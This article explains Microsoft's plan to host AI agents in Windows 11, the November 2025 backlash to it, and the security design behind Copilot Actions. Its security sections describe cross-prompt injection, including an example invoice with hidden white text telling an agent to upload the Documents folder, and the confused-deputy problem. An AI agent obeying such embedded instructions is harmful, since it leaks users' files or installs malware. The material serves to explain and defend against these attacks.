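# Public reaction to Microsoft's "agentic OS" plan for Windows, and the security case against it

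## What an agentic operating system is and how its agents can be hijacked

An operating system is the software that starts a computer's programs, stores its files and controls what each program can access. Microsoft's Windows runs most of the world's desktop and laptop computers. In 2025 Microsoft began to call Windows 11, the current version, an "agentic OS", meaning an operating system that hosts AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) completes tasks for the user by choosing and carrying out steps such as clicking, typing or editing files.

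The phrase had appeared in print by 19 May 2025, in Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), a post mostly about how such a system could go wrong. That month, Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, told The Verge that Microsoft wanted agents to become "a part of the workload on the operating system" and a part of how people use their apps and devices, in an interview reprinted in BusinessGhana's *Windows is getting support for the USB C of AI apps*. Windows has always managed programs that people start and control, and under this plan it would also manage agents that start and control programs themselves.

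### What an agent does on a desktop

The most ambitious of Microsoft's agents for Windows in 2025 was Copilot Actions, an experimental part of the company's AI assistant, Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), it operates a person's apps and files by looking at the screen and then clicking, typing and scrolling as a human would. Agents of this kind run in a loop. If someone asks one to copy the totals from a folder of invoices into a spreadsheet, the software sends the model that request, along with a picture or text version of the screen. The model returns a next step, such as opening the first invoice. The software performs that step, captures the new screen and sends it back to the model. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or cannot continue.

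A plain chatbot only produces text. If someone asks it how to total a folder of invoices, it writes instructions, which may be wrong, and the person can follow or ignore them. In an agent, software carries out the model's answer directly as a command.

An ordinary program also acts without asking, but a programmer wrote its steps in advance. A photo organiser that sorts by date will do so whatever the photos show. Copilot Actions has no such script. Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) calls it a "general-purpose agent". Users describe a task in their own words, and the agent tries to complete it with whatever desktop and web applications it needs. This appeals to users because nobody has to write a separate program for each task first. It also means that nobody can say beforehand exactly which steps the agent will take, and that anything it reads along the way may change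 them.

Some of those steps will be wrong. Microsoft cautioned that users might see the agent make mistakes or struggle with complex interfaces, and conceded in a companion post on security that models sometimes "hallucinate", or produce false and unexpected output. Such errors occur at random, but the security problem is that someone may deliberately try to cause a particular one.

### How a document can take over an agent

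In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in material a model reads so that the model will follow them. Microsoft calls the attack cross-prompt injection, or XPIA, when the instructions are in documents, web pages or interface elements that the user did not write.

Suppose one of the invoices comes from a stranger who has added a line in white type on the white page, telling the agent to copy the Documents folder to a certain web address before finishing. The user never notices the line. When the agent opens the file, its software adds the file's text to the model's input, a single stream that also holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a list of available actions and the contents of every earlier invoice.

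The model has no reliable way to tell which part of its input the computer's owner wrote and which part a supplier wrote, though a person reading it would see the difference at once. It generates its output from everything in that input, so a sentence phrased as an order can influence the output no matter who wrote it. Developers put markers around outside material and train models to disregard orders inside them, which makes the attack fail more often. But the markers are only more input, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow those orders. The computer doesn't enforce either one as a rule, which is why researchers report the results of these attacks as success rates.

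If the model follows the stranger's line in the invoice, it next issues a command to upload the Documents folder. The agent's software runs this command like the earlier ones, because the command doesn't show whether the instruction came from the user or the invoice.

Older software had a similar problem. Attackers typed database commands into website forms, and badly written sites ran them. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treated the text as a command. Language models don't have separate channels for commands and other text. Microsoft staff had discussed the models' limits well before the Windows plan. *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff* (Davalos, 2024) quotes Sarah Bird, the company's chief product officer for responsible AI, as saying that "you can't rely on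 the model alone". Her example was jailbreaks, in which the user, rather than an outsider, tries to get a model to break its rules. She called them an inherent weakness of the technology.

The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the model is able to do. In a May 2025 post, Microsoft wrote that an injection in a simple chat app might break the model's rules or leak data from its memory. Once the model can operate tools on the computer, the result could be "full remote code execution", which means that an attacker elsewhere can run any commands they choose on the victim's machine. Microsoft ranked that as the highest severity of attack. The post also listed data exfiltration (sending private data to an attacker) and the installation of malware as possible results of XPIA, and Microsoft repeated this warning almost word for word on 16 October.

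Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which an outsider tricks a program into using legitimate authority that the outsider lacks. Whoever wrote the invoice needed no password, because the agent could already read the folder and reach the internet. The damage therefore depends on the agent's access at least as much as on the model's resistance to being tricked. That is the reasoning behind least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, and behind Microsoft's plan to run Copilot Actions in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own account. Least privilege is awkward to apply to a general-purpose agent because its maker cannot know in advance what tasks it will be given or what access they will need.

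### The Recall precedent

Before Microsoft described these risks, it had already been through a public fight over Recall, an AI feature that records much of what people do on their computers, and critics in 2025 judged the company by that fight. Recall, which Microsoft introduced on 20 May 2024, takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds and lets the user search the results. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft likened it to a private "photographic memory" and stressed that the snapshots were encrypted and stayed on the machine. Microsoft planned to release Recall on 18 June to buyers of Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computer with a chip for running AI models locally.

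Recall extracted the text from each snapshot and kept it in a database, so malware could find a large part of someone's digital life in a single file. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer, relayed a test by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who ran an off-the-shelf infostealer (malware that collects passwords and files) on a machine with Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint. Defender detected the malware, but its automatic response took more than ten minutes, and by then the Recall data had been stolen. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a script called TotalRecall, which copied the databases and screenshots and could search them for words such as "password". Android Authority, a technology news site, reported Hagenah's explanation that Recall stored the data in plain text. This can be consistent with Microsoft's statements about encryption, because disk encryption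 protects a stolen laptop that is off, but malware running in the owner's session can read whatever the owner can.

Beaumont's second objection, as Willison quoted it, was that Recall might suit an overloaded manager who wants to find last month's work, but that such people are a tiny share of Windows users. Everyone else would take on the risk without much of the benefit.

Microsoft made concessions in stages. On 7 June 2024, eleven days before the planned release, it made Recall opt-in, required users to prove their presence through Windows Hello (sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN) and encrypted the search database. On 13 June it dropped the broad release and said Recall would go first to Windows Insiders, who test Windows versions before general release. On 27 September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described a fuller redesign. Recall would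 process snapshots inside an enclave, a protected region of memory that even an administrator's programs cannot open, and release only what a user requested after signing in. Users could remove the feature entirely, and an outside security firm had tested the design. Insiders received the preview on 22 November, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) introduced the general release, still labelled "preview", on 25 April 2025, eleven months after the first announcement.

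Microsoft's redesign of Recall was substantial and answered the main technical complaints, but the company had been days from shipping a weaker version and changed course after outsiders objected. The repair is also a limited guide to securing agents. Recall's flaw was that the wrong programs could read its stored data, which engineers have long known how to prevent with encryption, isolation and a sign-in before access. An agent that handles invoices has to read the ones strangers send, and locking up the user's files does not help once the user has given the agent access to them.

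### What Microsoft announced between May and October 2025

Microsoft announced the first agent for Windows on 6 May in *Introducing a new generation of Windows experiences* (2025). The agent worked in the Settings app. A user could type "my mouse pointer is too small", and the agent would recommend a fix or, with permission, make the change. Windows Insiders got it first. General release began on 22 July on Copilot+ PCs with Snapdragon chips, in English only, and the agent reached machines with AMD and Intel chips by 29 August. By then, according to Microsoft's *Windows 11 is the home for AI on the PC* (2025), it covered hundreds of settings and could undo any change it made. An attacker would gain little from hijacking an agent like this, because it works from a sentence the user has typed and can only change settings.

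The larger change came on 19 May at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. Microsoft's *Advancing Windows for AI development* (2025) promised native support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic had introduced about six months earlier. MCP gives agents a common way to find out what a piece of software can do and to use those functions. Software that offers its functions this way is called an "MCP server", and Windows would supply several, including one for the file system. A registry would list the servers that met a security baseline. Microsoft also introduced App Actions, which lets developers open individual features of their apps to agents. Agents' access to MCP servers would be off by default, and the first preview would go only to selected developers.

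In a security post the same day, Microsoft acknowledged that authentication in MCP was optional, that developers were releasing many servers after minimal security review, and that agents running with a user's full privileges could expose passwords and access tokens. Microsoft planned for Windows to route all MCP traffic through a trusted intermediary and ask the user to approve each pairing of an app with a tool, but said some protections might not be in force during the developer preview. DevClass' *MCP will be built into Windows to make an ‘agentic OS’* promptly reported the plan alongside existing worries about the security of MCP software.

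On 16 October Microsoft extended the idea to consumers. Windows 11 users could now turn on "Hey Copilot", a spoken phrase that starts a conversation with the assistant. Copilot Vision, which analyses what is on the screen, became available in every market where Microsoft offers Copilot. Insiders could connect Copilot to their email, calendars and cloud storage, including Gmail and Google Drive. These connectors were for finding things, but they gave Copilot access to inboxes, which consist largely of text that other people wrote. In a private preview, users could right-click local documents in the file browser and have Manus, a general agent from another company, build a website from them. Copilot Actions, which Microsoft had announced in May for web tasks such as booking a restaurant table, would soon work on files stored on the PC. In five months the plan had expanded from an agent that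 adjusts the mouse pointer to one that could open a PDF from any source and act on its contents.

Free security support for Windows 10 had ended two days earlier, on 14 October. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Microsoft brings you Windows 11, now including AI updates* that an estimated hundreds of millions of devices would lose automatic security fixes, and that many of them were too old to run Windows 11. Owners could pay for another year of fixes, and some, including those in the European Union, could get the year for free. Brenna Stevens of the Oregon State Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, said users now had to choose between exposing themselves to cyberattacks and throwing out their old computers. Microsoft offered the new AI features as a reason to upgrade. Windows 10 users who upgraded to stay secure would move to the version that Microsoft was preparing for agents.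 Copilot Actions was optional and off by default, however, and on 16 October the version that works on local files had not yet reached even the Insiders.

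## The public backlash of November 2025

On 10 November 2025, Pavan Davuluri posted on X to advertise a session at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference for IT departments, developers and business customers. He wrote that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS, connecting devices, cloud, and AI", and invited people to see what "frontier firms" (Microsoft's name for companies that build AI into their daily work) were doing with it.

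Little of this was new. Microsoft had used the phrase since May, and Windows Central's *Forget clicks* had already quoted Davuluri calling the operating system "increasingly agentic". But the post came four weeks after free support for Windows 10 ended, gave no hint of what an agentic OS would do for users, and was open to replies. Hundreds of people replied, most of them angrily.

### The replies and the counts

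The most prominent reply came on 11 November from a programmer, Hasen Judi, and TechSpot (2025) printed it in full. It began, "Stop this non-sense. No one wants this." Judi wrote that Davuluri lived in a "Twitter bubble" of people who expected AI to make them rich, and that Windows users outside it talked to ChatGPT "and that's about it".

By 13 November Davuluri had limited replies to accounts he followed. vx-underground, a popular technology account, responded, "You will not silence us" (PiunikaWeb, 2025). People who could no longer reply reposted the message with their own comments, which were more hostile than before, according to Windows Latest's *Windows is turning into an Agentic OS* (2025).

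News sites reported different but consistent figures for the size of the reaction. On 14 November Windows Latest counted 487 replies, 247 likes and more than 700,000 views. HotHardware's *Windows Boss Ignites Angry Revolt Over Agentic OS* reported nearly 500 replies and over 865,000 views, and The Stack (2025) reported "more than 400" replies. Replies stopped near 487 because Davuluri had closed the thread, but anyone could still read and repost it, so views kept rising.

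The sites also disagreed about whether anyone had supported him. Windows Latest reported that none of the 487 replies was positive. Windows Central's *Windows president says platform is "evolving into an agentic OS"* found "a handful" of optimistic ones, and TechRadar's *Windows 11 users rebel* (2025) quoted one that called the plan a "productivity game-changer", though its writer suspected such people of repeating Microsoft's slogans. HotHardware cited a neutral reply from someone who asked whether the agent would belong to the user or to Microsoft. Windows Latest therefore overstated the case slightly, but the thread was still overwhelmingly negative.

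### What people objected to

Many of the complaints were about existing problems with Windows, which users thought Microsoft should be fixing instead of working on agents. TechRepublic's *Windows President Responds to AI Critics* (2025) quoted a reply from Waleed Alrashed, who wanted Windows 7 back, with "no bloat apps, no ads". Another user told Davuluri that Windows was turning into a "bug-ridden slop pile". TechRadar gave examples of what people wanted Microsoft to fix first: a right-click menu and a search function that were often slow, and a taskbar that, unlike the one in Windows 10, users could not move from the bottom of the screen.

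Others objected to the AI itself and to having no choice about it. According to TechRadar's *No one wants this*, users feared that Microsoft would put the new features on every Windows computer without a clear way to opt out, and that AI prompts would interrupt work on documents and spreadsheets. These fears were partly at odds with Microsoft's stated plan, in which Copilot Actions was optional and off by default.

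Many users did not believe the agent features would stay off by default. In January 2026, readers of Slashdot, a technology discussion site, argued about the plan under the title *Microsoft's Risky Bet That Windows Can Become The Platform for AI Agents*. One pointed out that the features were off by default. Another replied that Microsoft had a long history of using updates to turn on features that people had disabled, and complained of repeatedly having to hide the button for Cortana, Microsoft's earlier voice assistant. Such users had a more recent grievance in Recall. Windows Central wrote that Windows 11 forced people to have a Microsoft account and kept pushing them towards Copilot and OneDrive, the company's cloud storage. TechRadar's writer described a fear that the agent would become "a bot that also tries to sell you things".

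Privacy came up less often in the replies that news sites quoted, although PiunikaWeb included "too much data collection" in its list of long-standing complaints. One reader of Brinkmann's (2025) blog post *We know we have work to do* demanded in capital letters to have their privacy back, but planned to stay on Windows until another system could run their games with every graphics feature working.

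Software developers had their own complaint. On 13 November Gergely Orosz, an engineer who writes the widely read newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reposted Davuluri's message and wrote that he saw no reason for software engineers to choose Windows given its "weird direction". According to ITPro's *Microsoft's Windows chief wants to turn the operating system* (2025), Orosz thought that Microsoft had always been good at making tools for programmers, but that Windows no longer looked like something "a builder who wants OS control would choose". Developers matter to Microsoft beyond their share of its users because they write the programs that keep everyone else on Windows.

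Very few of the replies in the coverage concerned the risk that an attacker might hijack an agent. Tom's Hardware's *Top Microsoft exec's boast about Windows 'evolving into an agentic OS'* (2025) condensed the thread into one imaginary reply: nobody wants this, we are fed up with AI, Windows needs to run faster and Linux is looking good. Davuluri, who said he had read the comments, summed them up as about "reliability, performance, ease of use and more". TechRadar reported a worry that agents would give attackers another way into a PC, but it found that worry on Reddit. None of these outlets sorted all 487 replies by subject, so a few replies may well have raised the hijacking risk.

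The backlash and the security case against agents overlap less than they might seem to. Microsoft could have satisfied many of its critics by fixing bugs and speeding up menus, but instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice would have been just as dangerous to an agent that read them. The main exception is the demand for a reliable off switch, which would also protect users who turned agents off from having them hijacked.

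### Microsoft's answers

Davuluri replied to Orosz on 15 November and said his answer also applied to many other comments. "We know we have work to do on the experience," he wrote, citing "inconsistent dialogs" (Windows still mixes menus and message boxes from different eras) and the experience of power users, who customise their systems heavily. He said Microsoft cared deeply about developers, and that "words aren't enough".

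Davuluri conceded the complaint about quality but did not address the one about AI or mention agents. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Windows boss posts lackluster response to 'agentic OS' backlash* (2025) complained that he had offered no specific changes or dates. Brinkmann reported that the replies were as harsh as the first time and quoted one from a Microsoft MVP, an outside expert whom the company honours for helping other users. The MVP had used Windows since childhood, developed software almost exclusively on it and was now considering Linux.

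Ignite opened three days later, and Microsoft went ahead with the plan. Its new slogan for Windows was "Your canvas for AI". In *Evolving Windows*, a post for IT departments, Kinnestrand (2025) wrote that Windows was evolving "from an operating system into the canvas for AI", which was close to what the critics had feared.

Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) described how people would use agents in Windows. In Ask Copilot, a new box on the taskbar, a user would type "@" and the name of an agent, such as Researcher, which prepares reports. The agent would then work while the user did something else. It would appear on the taskbar as an icon, like an open program, with a badge showing its status. Pointing at the icon would bring up a card showing the agent's progress, and the agent could ask questions through notifications. Microsoft expected agents to become "as easy to use and common as applications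 on Windows". Ask Copilot was opt-in, and a company's IT department would decide which agents its staff could use.

Microsoft argued that computing had always been "a series of steps, keystrokes and mouse clicks", and that with agents, users would only have to describe the result they wanted. In one of its examples, Anthropic's assistant Claude would, with the user's consent, search a PC for meeting notes and status updates, write a project summary from them and have it ready to send by email. That would save many office workers significant time, but the agent would also read many files written by other people.

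Microsoft also had to explain why agents belonged in the operating system, since people could already run them in a browser or an ordinary app. It argued that with a "patchwork of apps and middleware", every agent would have its own controls, IT departments would have no single place to set limits, and developers would have to adapt their software to each agent. Windows could give every agent an identity, a separate workspace and a record of its actions. Microsoft even wrote that this would make agents' interactions "more secure than traditional apps". This is a good argument for central control, even for people who distrust agents, because some users will install them whatever Microsoft does, but it is a weaker argument for promoting agents to people who don't want any.

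Microsoft's message was aimed mainly at businesses. TechRadar noted that Davuluri's original post was an advertisement to IT professionals and business leaders, but expected the same features to reach home users. Microsoft's *How Windows 11 brings AI into everyday work* cited the company's own 2025 survey, which found that 82% of executives planned to use agents to expand what their workforce could do, 80% of the global workforce lacked the time or energy for their daily tasks, and 53% of leaders said productivity had to rise. These figures help explain why Microsoft and its critics addressed different concerns, since an executive who buys Windows for ten thousand employees may want agents that the employees do not. But Devlin (2025), in *Microsoft Exec Mustafa Suleyman Calls AI Cynicism 'Mindblowing'*, described the mood even among businesses as "markedly more restrained" than Microsoft's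 message.

Microsoft also had commercial reasons for the plan. GeekWire (2025) compared it with Windows 3.0, which became dominant in the early 1990s because other companies wrote programs for it. If agents are the next kind of program, Microsoft would like them to depend on Windows in the same way. Revenue from Windows and devices had been roughly flat for three years and was $17.3 billion in the latest year, compared with $98 billion from Azure and other cloud services. Ed Bott, a journalist who has covered Microsoft for decades, told GeekWire in October that the company was thinking about "revenue first and foremost", because people who rely on AI features are easier to sell paid services to. Bott's account matches what many of the angry users believed.

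Other executives were less conciliatory than Davuluri. That weekend Satya Nadella, the chief executive, posted about "the net benefit of the AI platform wave", as Slashdot noted. On 19 November, the day after Ignite opened, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, complained on X about "cynics". "It cracks me up when I hear people call AI underwhelming," he wrote. He said he had grown up playing Snake on a Nokia phone and was amazed that people were unimpressed by a machine that could hold a fluent conversation and generate any image or video.

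Suleyman didn't mention Windows, but Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO pushes back against critics after recent Windows AI backlash* (2025) treated his post as part of the same argument. If so, he was answering a point that few of Davuluri's critics had made. Most said they didn't want AI in their operating system, and someone can be impressed by a chatbot and still not want that. Windows Central also cited a recent test by The Verge in which Copilot mostly failed at the tasks shown in its advertisements. In a promotional video that Microsoft posted on 12 November, during the argument over Davuluri's post, someone asked Copilot for help making text bigger. According to The Stack, Copilot led the person to enlarge everything on the screen, although Windows has a setting for text size alone.

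### How widespread the anger was

The replies show what the critics cared about and how strongly, but not what share of Windows users agreed. People annoyed by the post had more reason to reply than people who didn't mind it. Even by Windows Latest's lower view count, there was only about one reply per 1,400 views. Windows Central argued that the critics were not a small minority, because readers reacted the same way to almost all coverage of the plan. That is some evidence of wider opposition, but people who comment on Windows news are probably similar to those who reply to the Windows president.

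The Verge, as summarised in Slashdot's *As Windows Turns 40, Microsoft Faces an AI Backlash*, compared the reaction to the controversy over Windows 8, the 2012 version whose redesign put off many long-time users. The early complaints about Windows 8 reflected a wider problem. But Windows 8 changed the screen everyone saw when they turned on their computer, whereas the agents were optional and few of the people objecting could have tried one.

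Microsoft probably has better evidence of what users think than anyone else. In his reply to Orosz, Davuluri said the company weighed what it heard directly against its "product feedback systems", and that the two "don't always match". He may have been implying that ordinary users were happier than the people on X, but he gave no figures, so outsiders cannot check this.

In October, Microsoft (2025) had published survey results favourable to AI in general. After using AI to make a decision, 41% of people reported feeling "more informed and smarter", and 61% of Gen Z and millennial respondents said AI had been good for their professional lives. We can learn little about the backlash from either result. The first comes from people who had already chosen to use AI, and someone who likes asking a chatbot for advice may still object to an agent that opens their files. In 2026, Windows Central's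 *Microsoft crowns Copilot king of productivity on Windows 11* cited reports that hardly anyone was using Copilot on Windows. That fits the complaint that nobody had asked for it, though people also ignore features they have no strong feelings about.

Many critics threatened to leave, and one told Davuluri that he had already moved to Linux after 42 years with Microsoft's products. The best public data on whether others also switched comes from Steam, the largest PC game store, whose owner, Valve, surveys its users' computers every month. The figures below are from Club386's *Steam hardware survey shows how Linux is slowly eating into Windows* (2025), Valve (2026) and GaugeDB's *Steam Linux Market Share* (2026).

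| Steam survey | Windows | Linux | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 94.79% | 3.20% | 2.02% |
| January 2026 | 94.62% | 3.38% | 2.01% |
| November 2026 | 93.57% | 4.18% | 2.25% |

Over the year, Windows lost a little more than one percentage point of share, most of it to Linux, whose share grew by almost a third. Valve's handheld console, the Steam Deck, also runs a version of Linux, but GaugeDB found that most of the rise came from other versions, so handheld purchases alone do not explain it.

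It is hard to credit the backlash with much of Linux's rise on Steam. Linux had been gaining share for years, from 1.16% in November 2021, and its 3.20% in the month of Davuluri's post was already well above its average of 2.53% for the previous twelve months. *A real shame* (Hales, 2026) reported in June that Linux had lost share for three months in a row after reaching a high point in early 2026. Valve surveys a different sample each month, so some of these movements are noise. The survey also covers only Steam users, who play games on PCs, so it leaves out most office computers.

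Zorin OS, a version of Linux for people used to Windows, passed one million downloads in just over a month, and its developers said that 78% came from Windows machines. Windows Central cautioned that some people download a system out of curiosity and never install it. When the total reached two million, Windows Central's *Zorin OS 18 has reached 2 million downloads* (2026) named the end of Windows 10 support as a likely cause. People whose computers are too old for Windows 11 have a reason to try Linux whatever they think of agents.

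The end of Windows 10 support also weakens the evidence in Microsoft's favour. *Windows 11 breaks the billion-user mark, faster than Windows 10* (Pippig, 2026) reports that Windows 11 passed one billion users towards the end of 2025, up 45% in a year. Many of them probably upgraded because of that deadline, so the number is weak evidence that they liked the new system.

The figures rule out a mass departure from Windows, but they do not show that the people who stayed were content. Tom's Hardware had doubted from the start that users would leave en masse as long as Microsoft didn't force the features on anyone. All these statistics would count Brinkmann's reader who wanted both privacy and working games as a satisfied Windows user. The anger was clearly common among developers and enthusiasts, but how far it extended to everyone else remains unknown.

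The backlash changed how Davuluri talked about Windows. By the time GeekWire interviewed him in 2026, he had stopped calling it an agentic OS. He said instead that its users would "continue to be users" and that Windows would also add "agentic workloads".

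## Microsoft's warning and the design it described

On 17 November 2025, a week after Davuluri's post, Microsoft began to give Windows Insiders the version of Copilot Actions that works on local files. The same day, it added a warning to the feature's support page that malicious content in a document could make an agent leak data or install malware. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* reported the warning as part of "a new support document". Microsoft had published the warning before the argument on X began, so it was not a concession to the critics, though it could look like one to anyone who had just followed the argument.

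### When the warning appeared

The warning that alarmed people comes from Microsoft's security post of 16 October, 25 days before Davuluri's post. Thurrott's *Microsoft Explains How It Will Secure AI Agents in Windows 11* identified its author as Dana Huang, corporate vice president of Windows Security. Huang wrote that "malicious content embedded in UI elements or documents can override agent instructions" (UI elements are the buttons, menus and text boxes on a screen), and listed data exfiltration and malware installation as possible results, as Microsoft's May post had. In the same post, Microsoft announced that Copilot Actions would be off by default. A month later, Windows Central reported the default as newly confirmed by Microsoft because of the danger.

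Microsoft also first published the support page on 16 October, according to the editor's note on its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). The page was short at first. In a copy stored early on 17 November, Microsoft explained what an agent workspace was and promised instructions for turning it on "at a later date", but did not mention prompt injection. The update later that day added Huang's sentence word for word, a set of security principles, the missing instructions and a list of the folders that agents could open. According to the editor's note, Microsoft updated the page because the rollout to Insiders was starting, and SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reported the warning in that context.

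Microsoft added the warning to an existing support page on 17 November, the day testers could first turn the feature on. Until then, the warning had appeared only in blog posts, so people who consulted the support page would not have seen it. TechRadar correctly traced the alarm to an October document that Microsoft had since updated, whereas Windows Latest (2025) wrote on 30 November that Microsoft had published the document that month. The anger on X may have affected how Microsoft phrased the update, but it cannot have prompted the warning, which was already a month old.

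The sentence was still in Microsoft's Windows security book, a reference guide, in April 2026. By then Microsoft had softened the sentence before it, which now said that models "might be incorrect" instead of that they "hallucinate".

### How the advice to users changed

On 17 November Microsoft told people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". Brink copied the passage for members of a Windows help forum in *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, and Tom's Hardware quoted the same words. By 30 November Microsoft had changed the wording. Windows Latest quoted the new advice to read the page and "understand the security implications of enabling an agent on your computer". The editor's note lists the updates of 17 November and 5 December but not this change.

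Microsoft first advised people who did not understand the risks to leave the feature off. It now recommends understanding the risks, but no longer tells people who don't to leave the feature off. Microsoft also moved the advice from beside the description of the switch to directly after the warning about hijacking, which is a sensible place for it. Beside the switch, Microsoft now explains that the feature "has no AI capabilities on its own" and is "a security feature for agents like Copilot Actions". That is accurate, since the switch only creates the account and workspace in which an agent runs. But Copilot Actions stays disabled until someone turns the switch on, so anyone deciding whether to turn it on is also deciding whether to accept the risk in the warning.

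A user could turn the feature on without reading either version. It's FOSS's *Microsoft's New Windows AI Feature Comes With Warnings About Malware* reproduced a dialog that directed people to the setting. The dialog listed the folders that Copilot would be able to work with and included a note that the feature "may impact the performance or security of your device", but it did not mention hijacking, stolen data or malware.

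### One switch for the whole computer

The switch, labelled "Experimental agentic features", is in the Settings app. Turning it on requires an administrator account, which can change settings for the whole machine and which the owner of a home PC usually has. The switch then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Brink showed that it changes a single machine-wide value in the Windows registry, the system's database of settings.

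One parent can therefore turn on agents for a family, and a teenager with a standard account cannot turn them off. Under Microsoft's principles, an agent must never have more permissions than the user who started it, which rules out an agent working for one person opening another person's private files.

In a workplace, the IT department decides whether to allow agents. Microsoft gave administrators policies that enable or disable the agent workspace on each device, and separate policies for the connectors through which agents use other software. Home users have to judge the risk themselves.

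At first the switch did very little. Windows Latest turned it on in the first test version to include it and found that the workspace "doesn't work right now". An update to the Copilot app put the switch to use, but according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025), that update was reaching Insiders gradually and excluded the European Economic Area. Very few people could have run the agent in the week when the warning made headlines.

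### An account of its own

An ordinary program runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, so a photo editor can open every file its user can open, not just photos. Copilot Actions instead runs under a separate agent account, which Windows creates only after someone enables the workspace. It is a standard account, without administrator powers. Microsoft compared sharing files with this account to sharing them with a relative or co-worker who uses the same PC.

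Windows enforces the arrangement with access control lists. Every file and folder has a list of accounts and what each may do with it, such as read or change it. When a program tries to open a file, Windows checks the list for the account the program is running under and allows or refuses the request. The language model plays no part in this check, so even persuasive text that an attacker hides in a document cannot make Windows open a file that the agent account has no permission to read. This makes access control lists a much firmer defence than training a model to ignore suspicious instructions.

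However, they are only as strict as the permissions on them. The agent account starts without access to most of the user's profile, the folder where Windows keeps a person's files and much of their programs' data. In the first preview, turning on the switch gave the agent read and write access to six known folders in that profile, even if the user had moved them to another drive: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The agent could also open any folder that every account on the machine can open, such as the public profiles people use for sharing files, and run any application installed for all users. Microsoft suggested that people who wanted to limit which applications the agent could run could install them for particular users only, but few home users are likely to reinstall their software to do this.

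Access control lists do not solve the confused-deputy problem either. If an account has permission to read a folder, Windows lets it read the files regardless of what happens to them afterward.

### How a separate session differs from a virtual machine

The agent works in its own Windows session. Windows creates a session when someone signs in, giving them a desktop with its own open windows, clipboard, and keyboard and mouse input. Two people who share a PC can both be signed in and running programs without seeing each other's desktops. Windows treats Copilot Actions much like another signed-in user. Because of an early bug, people who tried to shut down while the agent was active could get the message "Someone else is still using this PC."

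Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that this separation makes it harder for an agent to imitate a window on the user's desktop, send false keystrokes to the user's programs or pick up data from the user's session. Microsoft also keeps a list of the Windows security boundaries it intends to repair when someone finds a serious way through them, which includes the boundaries between users and between sessions. The workspace relies on these boundaries, so a bug that let an agent escape into its user's session would normally qualify for a security update.

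The two sessions still share one copy of Windows, including its kernel, the central part of the system that controls memory, hardware and every other program. Malware that exploited a flaw in the kernel could take over the whole computer, including the user's session.

A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, provides a stronger barrier. A small layer of software called a hypervisor separates it from the real computer. Windows already includes a virtual machine for running untrusted programs, called Windows Sandbox. According to Microsoft, it runs a separate kernel, contains none of the programs installed on the PC and deletes its contents when the user closes it. Malware that took over the sandbox's kernel would still have to break through the hypervisor before the sandbox closed, or it would be deleted.

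Microsoft chose a session because, for common operations, it is "more efficient than a full virtual machine". It is also more convenient, since the agent can use the programs already on the PC, whereas a user would have to install them in Windows Sandbox each time. Windows Sandbox is also unavailable in the Home edition of Windows and allows only one copy at a time, and Microsoft wanted each agent to have its own workspace. In June 2026 Microsoft described lightweight virtual machines as a future option for "higher-risk workloads", including agents that process sensitive data. An agent that reads someone's Documents folder seems to fit that description.

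Even so, a virtual machine would not have solved the main problem, because an agent needs access to files to sort them. If the user shares the Documents folder with a virtual machine, an agent inside can read it. Microsoft's definition of the boundary between users forbids access to another user's data "without being authorized". Windows has authorised the agent, so a hijacked agent that copies tax returns out of Documents does not cross any boundary on Microsoft's list.

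### Signatures, logs and requests for approval

Microsoft requires agents that integrate with Windows to have a digital signature, which identifies the publisher and shows whether anyone has altered the program since it was signed. Windows can block a malicious or badly made agent by revoking its certificate. Similar rules cover agent connectors, Microsoft's name for the MCP servers that Windows lists. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), Windows lists only connectors that have a signature and declare the capabilities they need, although developers can relax the checks on their own machines for testing. Calls to a connector go through the intermediary that Microsoft had planned in May, which checks permissions and records each call. According to the support page from its 5 December version onward, connectors run in the agent workspace by default.

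These rules deal with malicious software, but prompt injection doesn't require any, because the agent that reads the attacker's document can be a genuine, signed copy of Copilot.

The separate account lets Windows log whether the agent or the user took each action. Microsoft's principles call for a "tamper-evident" log, in which nobody can alter an entry without leaving a trace. At Ignite, Microsoft described event logs that IT administrators could use to see when agents had called connectors and where errors had occurred. Home users could check the agent's actions in the Copilot app, but Microsoft did not explain how they would verify that the record was complete.

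The remaining protection was the user, who could watch Copilot Actions work and take over at any point. Microsoft asked testers to "please monitor their work closely", but the workspace is meant to let an agent work in the background while the user does something else. Someone who has to watch the agent sort 200 files saves some clicking but little time.

Microsoft wrote that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for important steps. It did not define which steps are important, or explain whether fixed rules in the software or the language model would decide when to ask. This matters for security because an attacker who takes control of the model can also influence its decisions about when to ask. A fixed rule, such as requiring a click from the user before the agent sends any file, would still apply.

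### Where the first preview fell short of the principles

The November support page set out how agents on Windows should behave. One goal was that "users approve all queries for user data as well as actions taken". Windows Central's *Microsoft just revealed how Windows 11 is evolving into an agentic OS* listed the principles and concluded that Microsoft was taking its responsibility very seriously and that an agent could see only "what you've given it". Further down, the support page described a preview that worked differently.

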